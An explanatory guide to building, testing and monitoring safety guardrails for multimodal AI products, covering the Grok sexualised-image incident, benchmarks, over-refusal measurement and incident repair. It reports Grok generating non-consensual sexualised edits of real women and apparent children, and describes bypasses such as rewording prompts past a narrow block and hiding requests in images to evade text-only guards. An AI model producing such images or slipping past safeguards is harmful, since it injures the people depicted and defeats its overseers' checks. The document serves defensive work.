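Grok has an account on the social network X, and users could ask it to edit the picture in a post by replying to that post. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, many people asked it to put women in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok posted the results publicly, often below the original photograph.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 images that Grok had produced on X. From these, it estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not determine how many were edits of real people's photographs made without their consent, so the number of non-consensual images was probably lower than 3 million, though even a small fraction of that total would mean many victims.

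X first limited the feature to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. This applied to subscribers too. X also said it would block users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal.

The change did not protect people everywhere Grok was available. *The Guardian* reported soon afterwards that the standalone version of Grok, available through a web browser, still turned photographs of clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis. The newspaper's reporters could post the results on X. Their test cannot show how often this worked.

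The British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation on 12 January, two days before X announced its change. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) covers the duties of X's provider to protect users from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and CSAM. The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January under the EU's Digital Services Act. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to its service in the EU.

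Ofcom's case was still open at its latest update, on 14 October, and the regulator had made no finding that X broke the law. It had discovered that, under certain conditions, accounts without a verified age could still view pornography behind X's age checks. This problem was not directly related to Grok, and X fixed it. Ofcom then narrowed the case to the duties on illegal content, setting aside the part about protecting children from harmful content, though it may return to that part. It plans another update later this year. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X failed in its duties, it will first issue a provisional notice, to which X can respond.

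The case shows that fixing one interface does not necessarily fix others that use the same model. It does not prove that a shared gateway would have prevented the harm, because the newspaper's test could not show whether the standalone version had no equivalent check, a looser policy or a check that failed. After fixing a severe violation, a company should repeat the same request through every app, website and programming interface that offers the model. A social network also needs a separate check when users post pictures, because some people will make them elsewhere.

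### How provider and deployer share the work

A provider and the company that uses its model each know things that the other doesn't. The provider can compare traffic from many customers and may recognise an attack that each customer has seen only once. The deploying company knows what its product is for and may know whether a user is a child. It can also interview a user, suspend an account or correct a mistake in its own app, whereas the provider may know the user only as an ID code.

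The provider is therefore in the best position to train the model to refuse, maintain basic checks and act against customers who misuse the service. The deploying company has to choose suitable settings, add rules for its own users and handle their complaints. Both need a way to pass on urgent reports. The law may give either party further duties, whatever their contract says.

A third company is often involved because cloud services host other firms' models, as Google Cloud does with Anthropic's Claude. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a Google classifier that looks for suspected CSAM in the images that users send to Claude. The classifier is separate from Anthropic's own filters and does not examine Claude's replies, so a deploying company would be wrong to assume that the host's "CSAM filtering" covers both images sent to Claude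 and its replies.

The deploying company's software also has to recognise when another company has blocked something. When Google's classifier blocks a request to Claude, it returns status code 200, which web software normally treats as success, and gives the reason for the block in the message. A product that records only error codes would miss these blocks, so the company might not notice that someone had repeatedly tried to upload abuse images.

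Protection can also differ between models from the same host. Microsoft applies default filters to many models in its catalogue, with a stricter threshold for image models than for text models. But it does not offer filtering for certain model types under one of its hosting methods. Before launch, the deploying company should therefore find out what protects each model it uses and record who is responsible for every input and output check.

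### Open-weight models leave the checks to the deployer

The company in the example downloaded the image editor's model and runs it on its own servers, so no model provider is watching the traffic. The original developer may have trained the model to refuse some requests, but cannot see a new jailbreak, block a request or suspend a user. The company has to supply the input check, the output check and the staff who respond when a check finds something.

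AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) explains that customers can call the guardrail separately from Bedrock's models, including for models they host themselves. An image editor could call the guardrail once before generation and once after.

In this arrangement the company's software has to make both calls and act on the results. Bedrock's organisation-wide enforcement applies automatically to calls to models on Bedrock, so it would protect the chatbot if the chatbot used one of those models, but not the editor. Even if the central team has switched on enforcement, a developer could forget the editor's output check and receive no error. The company could prevent this by putting the calls in the gateway and making the model's server refuse traffic from anywhere else.

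Open-weight models also let a company choose its own guard model, keep users' pictures on its servers and adjust the rules without a provider's approval. A small company without safety specialists may still be better protected by a rented model with the provider's default checks, because it may lack the people to maintain a guardrail of its own.

### Giving product teams exceptions

Product teams often have good reasons for wanting a looser rule. A company that makes moderation software has to show its model the same threats and slurs that an ordinary chatbot would block. Microsoft says Azure customers can change severity thresholds but need approval to turn guardrails partly or fully off. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply, so a small firm with a legitimate need may have no way to get an exception.

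Central control can also break working products. AWS warns that adding an unsupported kind of filter to an enforced guardrail will cause failures when products call their models. Calls to models that guardrails do not support, such as those that turn text into numbers for search, will also return an error. If an administrator switched on enforcement for the whole organisation at once, either mistake could stop many products together. Each enforced guardrail also uses part of the product account's quota, so adding one centrally could push a busy product over its limit.

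Introducing a policy gradually reduces these risks. The administrator can attach a Bedrock guardrail to one account first, or use Model Armor's "inspect only" mode to record what a policy would have blocked. Existing checks for severe violations should stay on during the trial, because "inspect only" mode records violations without blocking them.

Exceptions are harder to arrange when the strictest setting always applies. For example, if a company enforces Bedrock's strongest sexual-content filter everywhere, its sexual-health service cannot loosen it. The central team can put that service's account in a separate group with its own setting, as long as a dedicated check for sexual images of real people still covers every product.

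An exception can also apply to only prompts or only replies. The moderation company needs its model to read threats, but not to write new ones. Bedrock allows different filter strengths for prompts and replies, and Google recommends separate templates for them. The company can therefore relax the check on prompts and keep the check on replies strict.

The scope of an exception also matters. In Azure, a company that sets a guardrail policy for its whole subscription can exempt a single deployment or, according to Microsoft, a whole resource group, which is a folder of related services. Exempting the group saves effort, but it probably also exempts any products the company adds to it later. Microsoft suggests exceptions for testing environments and for older deployments that cannot meet new requirements. Exempting older products is risky because attackers can use them for as long as they stay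 online. If such a product can generate images but cannot run the checks for severe violations, the company should disable its image generation until it can run them.

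## Testing guardrails before release

A guard model that did well in its developer's tests can still fail in a product, for example if the gateway drops an uploaded picture. A company should therefore test each whole product through every interface, with its release settings, and repeat the tests whenever a model, rule or setting changes.

### What the test suite contains

| Part | Contents | What staff measure |
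|---|---|---|
| Violations | Requests and finished content for every category in the safety policy | Share that gets through |
| Harmless look-alikes | Allowed requests that resemble violations | Share refused |
| Languages | Both of the above in every language the product accepts | The same shares, language by language |
| Combinations | Text with images, audio or video, where the meaning depends on both | Whether all the related verdicts are right |
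| Load | Traffic at its heaviest, with some checks deliberately switched off | Delay, and whether anything gets through unchecked |
| Past failures | Every confirmed failure, with variants | Whether any of them recurs |

Each test item needs an expected action and the version of the rule behind it. If the policy owner later allows previews of breast surgery, for example, the expected action for items showing those previews changes. People will also disagree about the expected action. In *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), two annotators independently chose whether to allow, warn, ask for verification or refuse for each of 27,819 items. They agreed on 85.5% of the items, and other people settled the rest.

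Regression tests are built from past failures. Engineers should save the exact request, files and settings behind each failure and add some translations and rewordings, because a hurried fix may work only on the original request. The tests should stay in the suite even after years of passing, since a new model can bring an old failure back.

### Measuring over-refusal

A product that refused everything would pass any test made up only of violations. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a text benchmark covering weapons, terrorism and serious crime, deals with this by pairing each of its more than 1,010 hostile prompts with a harmless one. It gives a model one score for risk and another for over-refusal. An image team could pair "put this actor's face on a naked body" with "put this actor's face on a film poster". The measure is:

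over-refusal rate = allowed requests refused or blocked ÷ allowed requests tested

Staff should count every case where the product fails to give a user what the policy permits, whether because the model refused or because a check raised a false alarm. They should also count cases where the product swaps an allowed picture for a blander one.

The rate at which a guard blocks harmless requests depends heavily on which ones the testers choose. In tests by Zhang, Guan and colleagues (*0%, 45%, or 99%*, 2026), a guard called WildGuard blocked 78 of 100 harmless requests selected for looking harmful, but only 13 of 100 ordinary ones. A company needs to test both kinds, because the look-alikes show which sorts of harmless request the guard wrongly blocks, while ordinary requests give a better idea of how often users will notice wrongful blocks.

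### Combinations, languages and load

He and colleagues test combinations by crossing two images with two requests. Applied to the example of the dress, the method gives four items:

| Instruction | Photograph of a real woman | Fashion designer's sketch |
|---|---|---|
| "Make the dress transparent" | Block | Allow |
| "Make the dress blue" | Allow | Allow |

A text-only check that blocks the word "transparent", an image-only check that blocks every photograph, and a check that allows everything would each get three of the four verdicts right. None of them assesses the text and picture together, so staff should count the group as passed only if all four verdicts are right.

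Risks that come from an image and a request together are hard for guards to detect. The general model that He and colleagues started from had an average F1 of 6.0% across the possible labels on this task. After training for the task, it reached 52.7%.

No test suite can cover everything, so a company should first cover severe violations in every language and combination of media that the product accepts. Fifteen combinations of media, twelve categories and twelve languages make 2,160 groups, and 100 items in each would mean 216,000 tests.

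Tests translated from English miss slang and local ways of asking, though they are a reasonable start. The African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark instead collected attacks from people working in African languages. According to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts, and the organisers validated 4,216. Coverage is still thin in places, with about 135 tests (3.2%) in Akan across all kinds of harm. The organisers published no results for any model.

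Tests of delay need realistic traffic because a check slows down sharply as it nears its capacity. A guard that takes 76 milliseconds per image and handles one at a time can process about 13 images a second. In a simple queueing model, with random arrivals and varying processing times, the average time including the wait is:

average time = 1 ÷ (images it can process per second − images arriving per second)

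The delay is about 0.3 seconds when 10 images arrive each second. At 12 images, it rises to almost 0.9 seconds, and some requests can hit a two-second limit. Real guards process several items at once, so engineers have to measure the delay on their own equipment. They should also switch off a check during the test and confirm that the product blocks severe categories as the policy requires.

### How OpenAI turned human attacks into an automated suite

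In March 2025, OpenAI published its tests of the image generator built into GPT-4o. It had asked outside testers to try to get past the product's safeguards, and it combined thousands of their conversations into an automated evaluation that it could rerun on the whole system. An AI grader scored both whether the outcome was safe and whether the product accepted requests that the policy allowed.

OpenAI built two more test sets. For one, it generated thousands of synthetic conversations from its written policies, so that every part of a policy had tests. The other used text prompts based on real-world scenarios. OpenAI ran all three sets with the guardrails alone (checks on prompts and finished images), and again with the chat model also able to refuse requests.

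| Test set | Safe outcomes, guardrails only | Safe outcomes, with refusals | Allowed requests accepted, guardrails only | Allowed requests accepted, with refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human testers | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Synthetic conversations | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On the human testers' prompts, adding refusals cut unsafe outcomes from 4.5% to 2.9%, but wrongly refused requests rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. On the real-world scenarios, both figures barely changed. Tests built from attacks can therefore overstate how often a model wrongly refuses ordinary users. OpenAI does not explain why the share of safe outcomes was lowest on the real-world set.

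The effect of refusals also varied by category. For violent, abusive or hateful images, refusals raised safe outcomes on human testers' prompts from 0.914 to 0.952 and cut acceptance from 0.917 to 0.795. For erotic content, safe outcomes rose only from 0.971 to 0.979 and acceptance fell only from 0.912 to 0.884. In both categories, acceptance fell by a little over three points for each point gained in safe outcomes. That loss is easier to justify for erotic content, which includes sexual images of real people.

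The human testers had few prompts in some areas. Only 25 covered instructions for illicit activities such as making weapons, and the reported score for safe outcomes was 0.999. One failure in 25 would give 0.96, so OpenAI must have averaged repeated runs, used a finer scale or misprinted the score. The synthetic set added 309 prompts in this category, with a lower score of 0.972 before refusals.

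Synthetic tests are good at filling such gaps, but they mostly cover what the policy's writers thought of, while human testers find failures that nobody expected. Replayed conversations are also limited, because the person who wrote the messages was reacting to an older system and would have changed tactics when the new one refused. A company therefore needs fresh human testing before major releases, and should add whatever the testers find to the automated suite.

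OpenAI has since replaced this generator with ChatGPT Images 2.0, 2.5 and 2.6, so the figures do not describe its current products. With Images 2.0, OpenAI also moved from matching content against a taxonomy to judging whether the outcome was harmful. It runs several separate evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors.

### What the public benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks let a company compare its system with others, but the best-known multimodal ones test only a small part of what a multimodal product does.

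- **VLGuard** contains safe and unsafe pictures with requests about them. It tests whether a model refuses the harmful requests and still answers the harmless ones.
- **MM-SafetyBench** pairs harmful requests with related pictures, 5,040 pairs in all, to test whether a picture makes a model more likely to comply.
- **MSTS** has 400 English prompts in 40 hazard categories, each with a text and an image that are fully unsafe only in combination. Its developers also translated the prompts into ten other languages.

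All three are tests of models that read a picture and answer in text. They do not test generated images, speech or video, so the owner of an image editor would learn very little from them about the editor's output check. MSTS has the most relevant combinations, but its ten prompts per category are far too few to show that a severe failure is rare.

MM-SafetyBench remains difficult. In November 2026, He and colleagues reported that their guard, JudiAct, cut the success rate of the benchmark's attacks from 40.8% to 25.3%.

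AILuminate, from MLCommons, covers the association's twelve hazard categories in text. It gives a whole chat system one of five grades, from poor to excellent, based on how often its answers violate the standard. A system that refused everything would therefore get a very good grade. Version 1.1 added French, according to TechBullion's *MLCommons Enhances AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*.

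AILuminate's general multimodal edition is not ready. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* described it in mid-2026 as research, including work on text-and-image interactions, so companies have no AILuminate grades to compare for ordinary multimodal use. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists a separate jailbreak benchmark that includes attacks combining text and images, but it tests only text answers.

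In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that counts over-refusal as well as harmful answers. The index combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals hold up under attack. It helps a company choose a model, but provides little information about guardrails the company adds itself.

### How a good score can mislead

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) grew out of problems that MLCommons' researchers found in version 0.5 of their benchmark. These problems could have given people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on fixing them for AILuminate, and in the process found many more, including some they had no fix for.

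The text in a multimodal test may reveal the danger in the picture. A model can then refuse correctly without using the image, as work on another benchmark, VLSBench, has shown. Staff can detect this by rerunning the tests without the pictures. If the score barely changes, the tests do not measure whether the guard understands pictures. *What We are Missing in Multimodal LLM Evaluation?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that most multimodal benchmarks reveal little about whether a model combines information from different media.

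Singh and colleagues criticise datasets including VLGuard and MM-SafetyBench for relying on synthetic images. A guard could do well on them and still misread a phone photograph or a screenshot. But synthetic images are the right material for testing an output check on an image generator, provided they come from that generator.

A model also scores higher on a test if it has trained on the test items. Training on VLGuard's training set will give a guard an advantage on its test set even if no item appears in both. He and colleagues searched for requests shared between their training data and two public benchmarks and found none, but they looked only for exact matches, which would miss a reworded request. For their own benchmark, they took the stronger precaution of keeping all variants from the same source on the same side of the split.

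A company usually cannot inspect a vendor's training data, so it needs some tests that the vendor has never seen. Gray Swan keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private for this reason. People who train the guard or choose its thresholds should not see the private tests either, or they will gradually fit the system to those tests.

An average can hide a complete failure in one category. Suppose a test suite has 5,000 violating examples, of which 50 concern biological weapons. A guard that misses all 50 and catches everything else has 99% recall. The GPT-4o tests include a milder example, a classifier that labels people in uploaded photographs as adults or children. OpenAI tuned it to label doubtful cases as children, so it recognised 97% of photorealistic children but only 77.6% of photorealistic adults. A single accuracy figure would hide both how well the classifier protects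 children and how often it mislabels adults who look young.

### How many refusals are the guardrail's own work

When a product refuses a harmful request, the refusal may come from the guardrail or from the model behind it. Published safety figures usually combine the two. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues counted them separately. When a guard that checks requests blocks one, the software returns a fixed message without sending the request to the model. The researchers therefore counted exact copies of that message as the guard's blocks, and had an AI judge count the refusals among the remaining answers.

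guardrail's share = guard's blocks ÷ (guard's blocks + model's refusals)

Researchers placed WildGuard, which reads only text, in front of two open-weight models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each test condition used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark.

| What WildGuard could read | Guard's blocks | Model's refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A placeholder, because the request was in the image | 0 | All | 0% |
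| A disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The 99% result can occur only in a test, because a deployed guard never receives the original request. Giving the guard that request also makes the product look much safer. Harmful answers fell to 1%, compared with 25–48% when the guard received what the attacker had sent.

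Testers can make this mistake without noticing. For example, MM-SafetyBench stores the original request next to the text that an attacker would send, without marking which is which. Zhang and colleagues examined the benchmark and the code of four other projects and found no published scores inflated by the mistake. But in their own tests of ECSO, a defence that reviews a model's answers when an image is present, the largest measured benefit was 63 percentage points when ECSO could read the original request and a statistically insignificant 3 points when it could not.

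Several controls make the main result convincing. In one, the researchers sent undisguised requests as text or in an image to rule out the disguise as the cause. When the requests moved from text to images, blocks by two text-only guards, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, fell from 100 and 81 to 0. GuardReasoner-VL, which also reads images, blocked 99 in both formats.

The test also included 200 harmless requests sent as images, of which 100 were ordinary and 100 resembled harmful requests. The text-only guards blocked none of these either, so they were failing to receive the images rather than misjudging them. GuardReasoner-VL closed the gap by reading images, but it was still inaccurate, blocking 11 of the ordinary requests and 81 of the look-alikes.

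The researchers devised the split between guard and model after collecting their first data, so they registered predictions and tested them on 20 new conditions, where the predictions held. They then repeated the whole comparison of original and disguised requests. The estimated inflation changed by a median of 3 points across twelve comparisons, and by more than 10 points in only one.

In early 2026, models gave fewer harmful answers to disguised requests in images than to the same requests in text, even with no added defence, but by August that difference had disappeared. Zhang and colleagues consider this consistent with vendors having updated their models, but they could not confirm it. One vendor retired its model before they could retest it. Even when they repeated tests with identical settings on different days, results varied by up to 10 points. A company that rents a model should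 therefore not assume that an earlier test still applies, even if it has changed nothing itself.

### Comparing the system with and without the guardrail

Measuring how much harm the guardrail prevents requires comparing the same system with and without it. The guardrail's share does not show this, because the model might have refused the same requests anyway. The figures below show harmful answers per 100 plain requests in the same study.

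| Model | Guard | Request in | Guard's blocks | Harmful answers without guard | Harmful answers with guard |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| InternVL3 | WildGuard | Text | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| InternVL3 | WildGuard | Image | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| Pixtral | WildGuard | Text | 100 | 45 | 0 |
| Pixtral | WildGuard | Image | 0 | 60 | 59 |
| Pixtral | GuardReasoner-VL | Image | 98 | 60 | 2 |

WildGuard blocked every text request in front of both models, so its recall was 100% and its share of the refusals was 100% each time. Yet it prevented 5 harmful answers on InternVL3 and 45 on Pixtral. The useful measures are differences:

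benefit = harmful outcomes without the guardrail − harmful outcomes with it

cost = over-refusal with the guardrail − over-refusal without it

OpenAI's GPT-4o figures compare guardrails alone with guardrails plus refusals, which shows what the refusals add. They don't show what the guardrails add, because that would require a test of the model's refusals alone. A complete comparison runs the same prompts on four versions: no protection, refusals only, guardrails only, and both.

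Image products tested without guardrails will produce pictures that violate policy, so a small team should run these tests in an isolated system and restrict access to the results. For child sexual abuse material, the law may forbid comparing versions with and without guardrails.

A small benefit is not a good reason to remove a guardrail. WildGuard looks almost unnecessary for text on InternVL3, but it would become the main protection if the company switched to Pixtral. The company should repeat the comparison whenever it changes the model.

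Small differences may also be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues reran identical requests, the overall rate of harmful answers changed by up to 7 points, and up to 28 of 100 verdicts changed. Their AI judges also gave rates that differed by a factor of two to four on the same responses. Staff should therefore run each prompt several times, use the same grader for both versions and have people check a sample of its verdicts.

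### Results that should stop a release

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| A past severe violation gets through again | Stop |
| The product shows unchecked content while a check for severe violations is off | Stop |
| Severe violations get through more often than the limit set in advance | Stop |
| Any category or language is clearly worse than in the current version | Stop until the team fixes it or the policy owner accepts the change in writing |
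| Over-refusal or delay exceeds its limit | Postpone, without loosening the checks for severe violations |
| A language or combination has no tests for severe violations | Release with it switched off |

The policy owner should not accept a decline for a severe category.

It is better to require a perfect result on tests of past failures and set a limit for new attacks than to stop the release after any severe violation in any test. Skilled testers nearly always find something, and OpenAI's recent image products all let through a small share of hostile prompts. Under the stricter rule, a company could never release anything, or its staff would learn to write easier tests. With a limit, each new severe failure must still be fixed and added to the regression tests, even if the total is within the limit.

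The policy owner should set these limits before anyone sees the results, because a team with a launch date will otherwise find reasons to discount failures. Staff should run every failed test on the version already in use. If that version fails too, postponing the new one leaves users exposed to the same failure, so the company should switch off the affected feature in both.

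## Monitoring, repairing and updating guardrails in use

After a product is released, users send it requests that no tester tried, and engineers keep changing the models and software around its guardrails. A guardrail that passed every test in March could be missing half of all violations by June without producing an error message, so the company will notice only if it measures the right things.

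### What to measure

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate, by category and product | Sudden changes | The reason for a change |
| Successful appeals | Harmless content that the checks block | Wrongly blocked users who give up |
| Random samples of allowed traffic | Violations that the checks miss | Very rare violations |
| User reports | Harm that reached someone | Violating content that pleased the person who requested it |

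Staff need separate block rates for each category and product, because a total can hide a failure. Suppose a company blocks 100,000 of its 10 million weekly requests, and 1,000 of those blocks come from the image editor's check for sexual images. If that check stops working, the total block rate falls only from 1.00% to 0.99%, but the editor's block rate for sexual images falls to zero.

Even a detailed block rate cannot explain why it has changed. In this invented example, an image editor receives 1 million requests a week, and its block rate falls from 1.10% to 0.65%. Either of two causes would produce the same fall:

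| | Before | Less abuse | Weaker check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violating requests | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 45% |
| Violations blocked | 9,000 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 1,980 | 1,990 | 1,980 |
| Block rate | 1.10% | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| Violations allowed | 1,000 | 500 | 5,500 |

A manager who watched only the block rate might take a drop as a sign of less abuse while 5,500 violations a week got through. Reviewers can tell whether abuse has fallen or the check has weakened by labelling a random sample of allowed requests. A sample of 2,000 would contain about one violation in the first case and about 11 in the second.

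Random samples will usually miss the rarest severe violations, so staff should also send a fixed set of known violations through the live product every day. If the guardrail catches fewer of them than it did last week, it has weakened, because changes in user behaviour cannot affect the result. A fixed set cannot reveal new kinds of attack. For CSAM, the set must consist of harmless photographs whose hashes are on a test list.

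The block rate can also fall because some traffic no longer reaches the check. Staff can detect this by comparing the number of calls on each model provider's invoice with the number in the gateway's records.

Appeals are most useful for spotting changes. If successful appeals in one language double after an update, staff know to check that language first. Appeals are much less reliable for estimating how many blocks are mistakes. In the "before" week, 1,980 of the 10,980 blocks, or 18%, were mistakes. If 1% of the wrongly blocked users appeal and 0.1% of the other blocked users do, the company receives about 29 appeals, of which about 20 succeed. Successful appeals then make up only 0.2% of all blocks but 69% of appeals, and neither figure is close to 18%. Reviewing a random sample of blocked requests gives a much better estimate.

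OpenAI's child-safety guide recommends giving users a visible way to flag harmful content and sending their reports to a monitored queue, with enough information for staff to make a decision. It also suggests arranging for expert organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to report CSAM directly. People without an account should be able to use the reporting form, because a woman whose photograph has been edited may never have used the product.

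### A repair from report to confirmation

Suppose a woman reports that someone used an image editor to make her clothes transparent. The editor allows some partial nudity in pictures of fictional adults but none in pictures of real people.

1. **Report.** Staff open a case and find the original request, each check's score, and the versions of the rule and models in use.
2. **Triage.** The rule has a severity of "critical", so the person on call takes the case immediately. One report is enough. A complaint about a swear word could wait for the weekly review.
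3. **Temporary block.** Within hours, the company switches off all editing of photographs of people. This stops many harmless edits too, so the block has a date by which someone must review it.
4. **Root cause.** An engineer replays the request and finds that the gateway sends the original photograph to the output check only for a user's first edit. On the second edit, the check had no evidence that the woman was real.
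5. **Permanent repair.** The engineer changes the gateway to send the original photograph every time.
6. **Regression test.** Testers add the request and some variants to the regression suite, then run the whole suite, including the harmless look-alikes.
7. **Release.** The central team sends the repair to every product that edits pictures, since a fix in one interface can leave another exposed, as Grok's did.
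8. **Confirmation.** Staff repeat the original request through every app and interface and check which version each is running. Only then do they lift the temporary block.

Staff should also search the records for other second edits that got through, because the woman who complained is probably not the only victim.

Putting a temporary block in place quickly matters more than completing the permanent repair quickly. If a fault lets through 40 violating pictures a day and the repair takes ten days, the company will produce 400 of them without a block, but only about 10 if it blocks the fault after six hours. The company should therefore record both the time from report to block and the time from report to confirmed repair.

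A new rule or a retrained model would not have helped in this case, because the photograph never reached the check. The right repair depends on the cause:

| Cause | Repair |
|---|---|
| The rule does not cover the case | Amend the rule and relabel the examples it affects |
| The guard model misjudges the content | Add examples and retrain it, or change the policy text it reads |
| The score falls just below the threshold | Recalculate the threshold on recent traffic |
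| The content never reaches the check | Correct the software that sends it |
| The check flags the content, but the product shows it anyway | Correct how the product handles the verdict |

### ChatGPT's image failure

In May 2026, researchers at Mindgard, a British AI security company, told OpenAI that ChatGPT could produce graphic and sexualised images. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S\*\* Crime Scene' Images* reports that, according to Mindgard, OpenAI first sent an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they could get past the block with minor changes.

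The BBC contacted OpenAI before reporting the failure in June, and OpenAI said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt. The researchers said further small changes still produced disturbing images. OpenAI said it was continuing to monitor the problem and add protections.

Mindgard's business is finding such weaknesses, and its claim does not show how often the variants worked, although the BBC did review examples of the images. An automated reply is harmless if a person reads the report soon afterwards, but the published timeline does not show when anyone at OpenAI read it.

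If the researchers are right about the variants, the early block was too narrow. Blocking one wording is a reasonable temporary measure, but an attacker can always reword a prompt. A lasting repair also needs an output check that detects the forbidden picture, whatever words produced it. The company should invite the person who found the failure to test the repair before closing the case.

### Controlled updates

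A guardrail's verdict depends on its policy text, guard model, prompt and threshold, and on the main model it protects. Engineers should therefore record a release number for the whole combination with each decision, and not only the policy version. An invented example might look like this:

```yaml
release: 42
policy: sexual-images-real-people-1.1
guard_model: image-guard-3.2
guard_prompt: 8
threshold: 0.991
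main_model: image-editor-7.0
roll_back_to: 41
```

If verdicts change overnight, staff can then see which part changed.

Before a new check takes over, engineers can run it silently on live traffic while the old one continues to make the decisions, as Anthropic did with its cascade. Suppose both examine the same million requests. The old check would block 10,000 and the new one 9,800, so they seem almost identical. In fact, they disagree about 3,800 requests:

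| | Requests | Violating | Harmless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocked only by the old check | 2,000 | 600 | 1,400 |
| Blocked only by the new check | 1,800 | 1,260 | 540 |

The new check would catch 660 more violations and wrongly block 860 fewer harmless requests. Reviewers can estimate these differences by labelling samples of only the requests on which the checks disagree, because the other requests add equally to both checks' totals. A silent run does not reveal violations that both checks miss or show how attackers will adapt, since they have no reason to change tactics until the new check blocks them.

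Engineers can then release the new check in stages, to 1% of users, 10%, 50% and finally everyone. Crashes, delays and over-refusal usually become obvious early. On 1% of the image editor's weekly requests, the old check would block about 110, so a new check that blocked 220 would stand out within a week. But a failure that affects one request in 100,000 would probably not appear. Engineers should also assign versions by account, or a user could resend a forbidden request until it reached the weaker version.

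An urgent repair for a severe violation should not wait for these stages. The company can apply a stricter check to everyone at once, accept some over-refusal, and then relax the check gradually.

If an update goes wrong, engineers should restore the whole previous release, because restoring only the old guard model could pair it with a threshold chosen for the new one. A rollback can also bring back old failures. If release 42 contained the repair for second edits, returning to release 41 would expose people to the same abuse again. Staff should run the regression suite on the old release before restoring it, and reinstate the temporary block if that release fails. They also need to know in advance who may approve such a change at short notice.

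### When a new main model breaks an old guardrail

Suppose an image generator refuses 95 of every 100 hostile requests and produces a violating picture for each of the other five. An output check with 90% recall lets through 0.5 of these pictures on average. If a new generator refuses only 80 requests and produces violating pictures for the other 20, a check with the same recall lets through two on average, four times as many.

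A new model can also make the check less accurate by producing content unlike anything in the check's training data. OpenAI added a thinking mode to Images 2.0 that can search the web and make several images from one prompt. It built on the safeguards from Images 1.5 and added others for the new risks, but the safeguards still caught a smaller share of violating images in thinking mode than in instant mode.

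Other, more mechanical failures occur when engineers replace a model without updating its guardrails. They may forget to retrain a probe that reads the model's internal activations. Or, if the old image generator returned one picture and the new one returns four, the existing safety software may check only the first picture.

A company should therefore treat a new main model as a new guardrail release. If it rents the model, it should use a fixed version when the provider offers one. The daily run of known violations may expose unannounced changes.

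### Action on accounts

Several blocked requests are stronger evidence against a user than one, but they are still not proof. If a check wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless requests, and 100,000 innocent users each send 100 harmless requests in a week, about 115 of those users would get three or more flags. This assumes that mistakes are independent, but a sex educator may send similar requests all week and get flagged for most of them. Three flags should therefore lead to a human review or a limit on further requests, not an automatic ban.

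OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes graduated penalties for developers' users, which currently apply to suspicious biological or chemical activity. OpenAI may first delay a streamed answer while it runs extra checks. After a high-confidence violation, it can block the user's safety identifier, a stable code that the developer sends with each request to identify the user.

If a developer's traffic repeatedly reaches high risk levels, OpenAI sends a warning and, usually after seven days, cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model. If a company sends forty products through one gateway, misuse of one product could therefore cut off the others. OpenAI recommends identifiers, which reduce this risk, but does not require them.

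Identifiers do not carry over between OpenAI's programming interfaces or between sessions, so developers have to send the same identifier each time. A gateway is a convenient place to add the identifier for every product. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a commercial gateway that sends them to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests sending a session ID for visitors who have not logged in, but a blocked visitor can easily get a new ID by starting a new session. For users with accounts, it suggests hashing their email addresses. This gives limited privacy, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them and look for matches. A random code stored with each account protects privacy better.

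Mistaken blocks are difficult to reverse because OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. The company using the model could give a wrongly blocked user a new identifier, but users who were rightly blocked will also want one. The company should therefore contact OpenAI before replacing an identifier and keep a record of why it did so.

### Patterns in traffic that staff cannot read

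Some misuse is recognisable only across several conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each question could be ordinary research, but together they may suggest an attack.

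Providers normally need to keep conversations to find such patterns. This conflicts with zero data retention, an option under which OpenAI does not keep a business customer's prompts and replies after processing them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to reconcile the two:

1. The customer keeps its content on infrastructure that it controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the content itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
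2. Automated systems examine related interactions together.
3. If they find signs of misuse, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity.
4. OpenAI uses this signal to decide whether to act. The customer can investigate in its own records and may share content with OpenAI to appeal.

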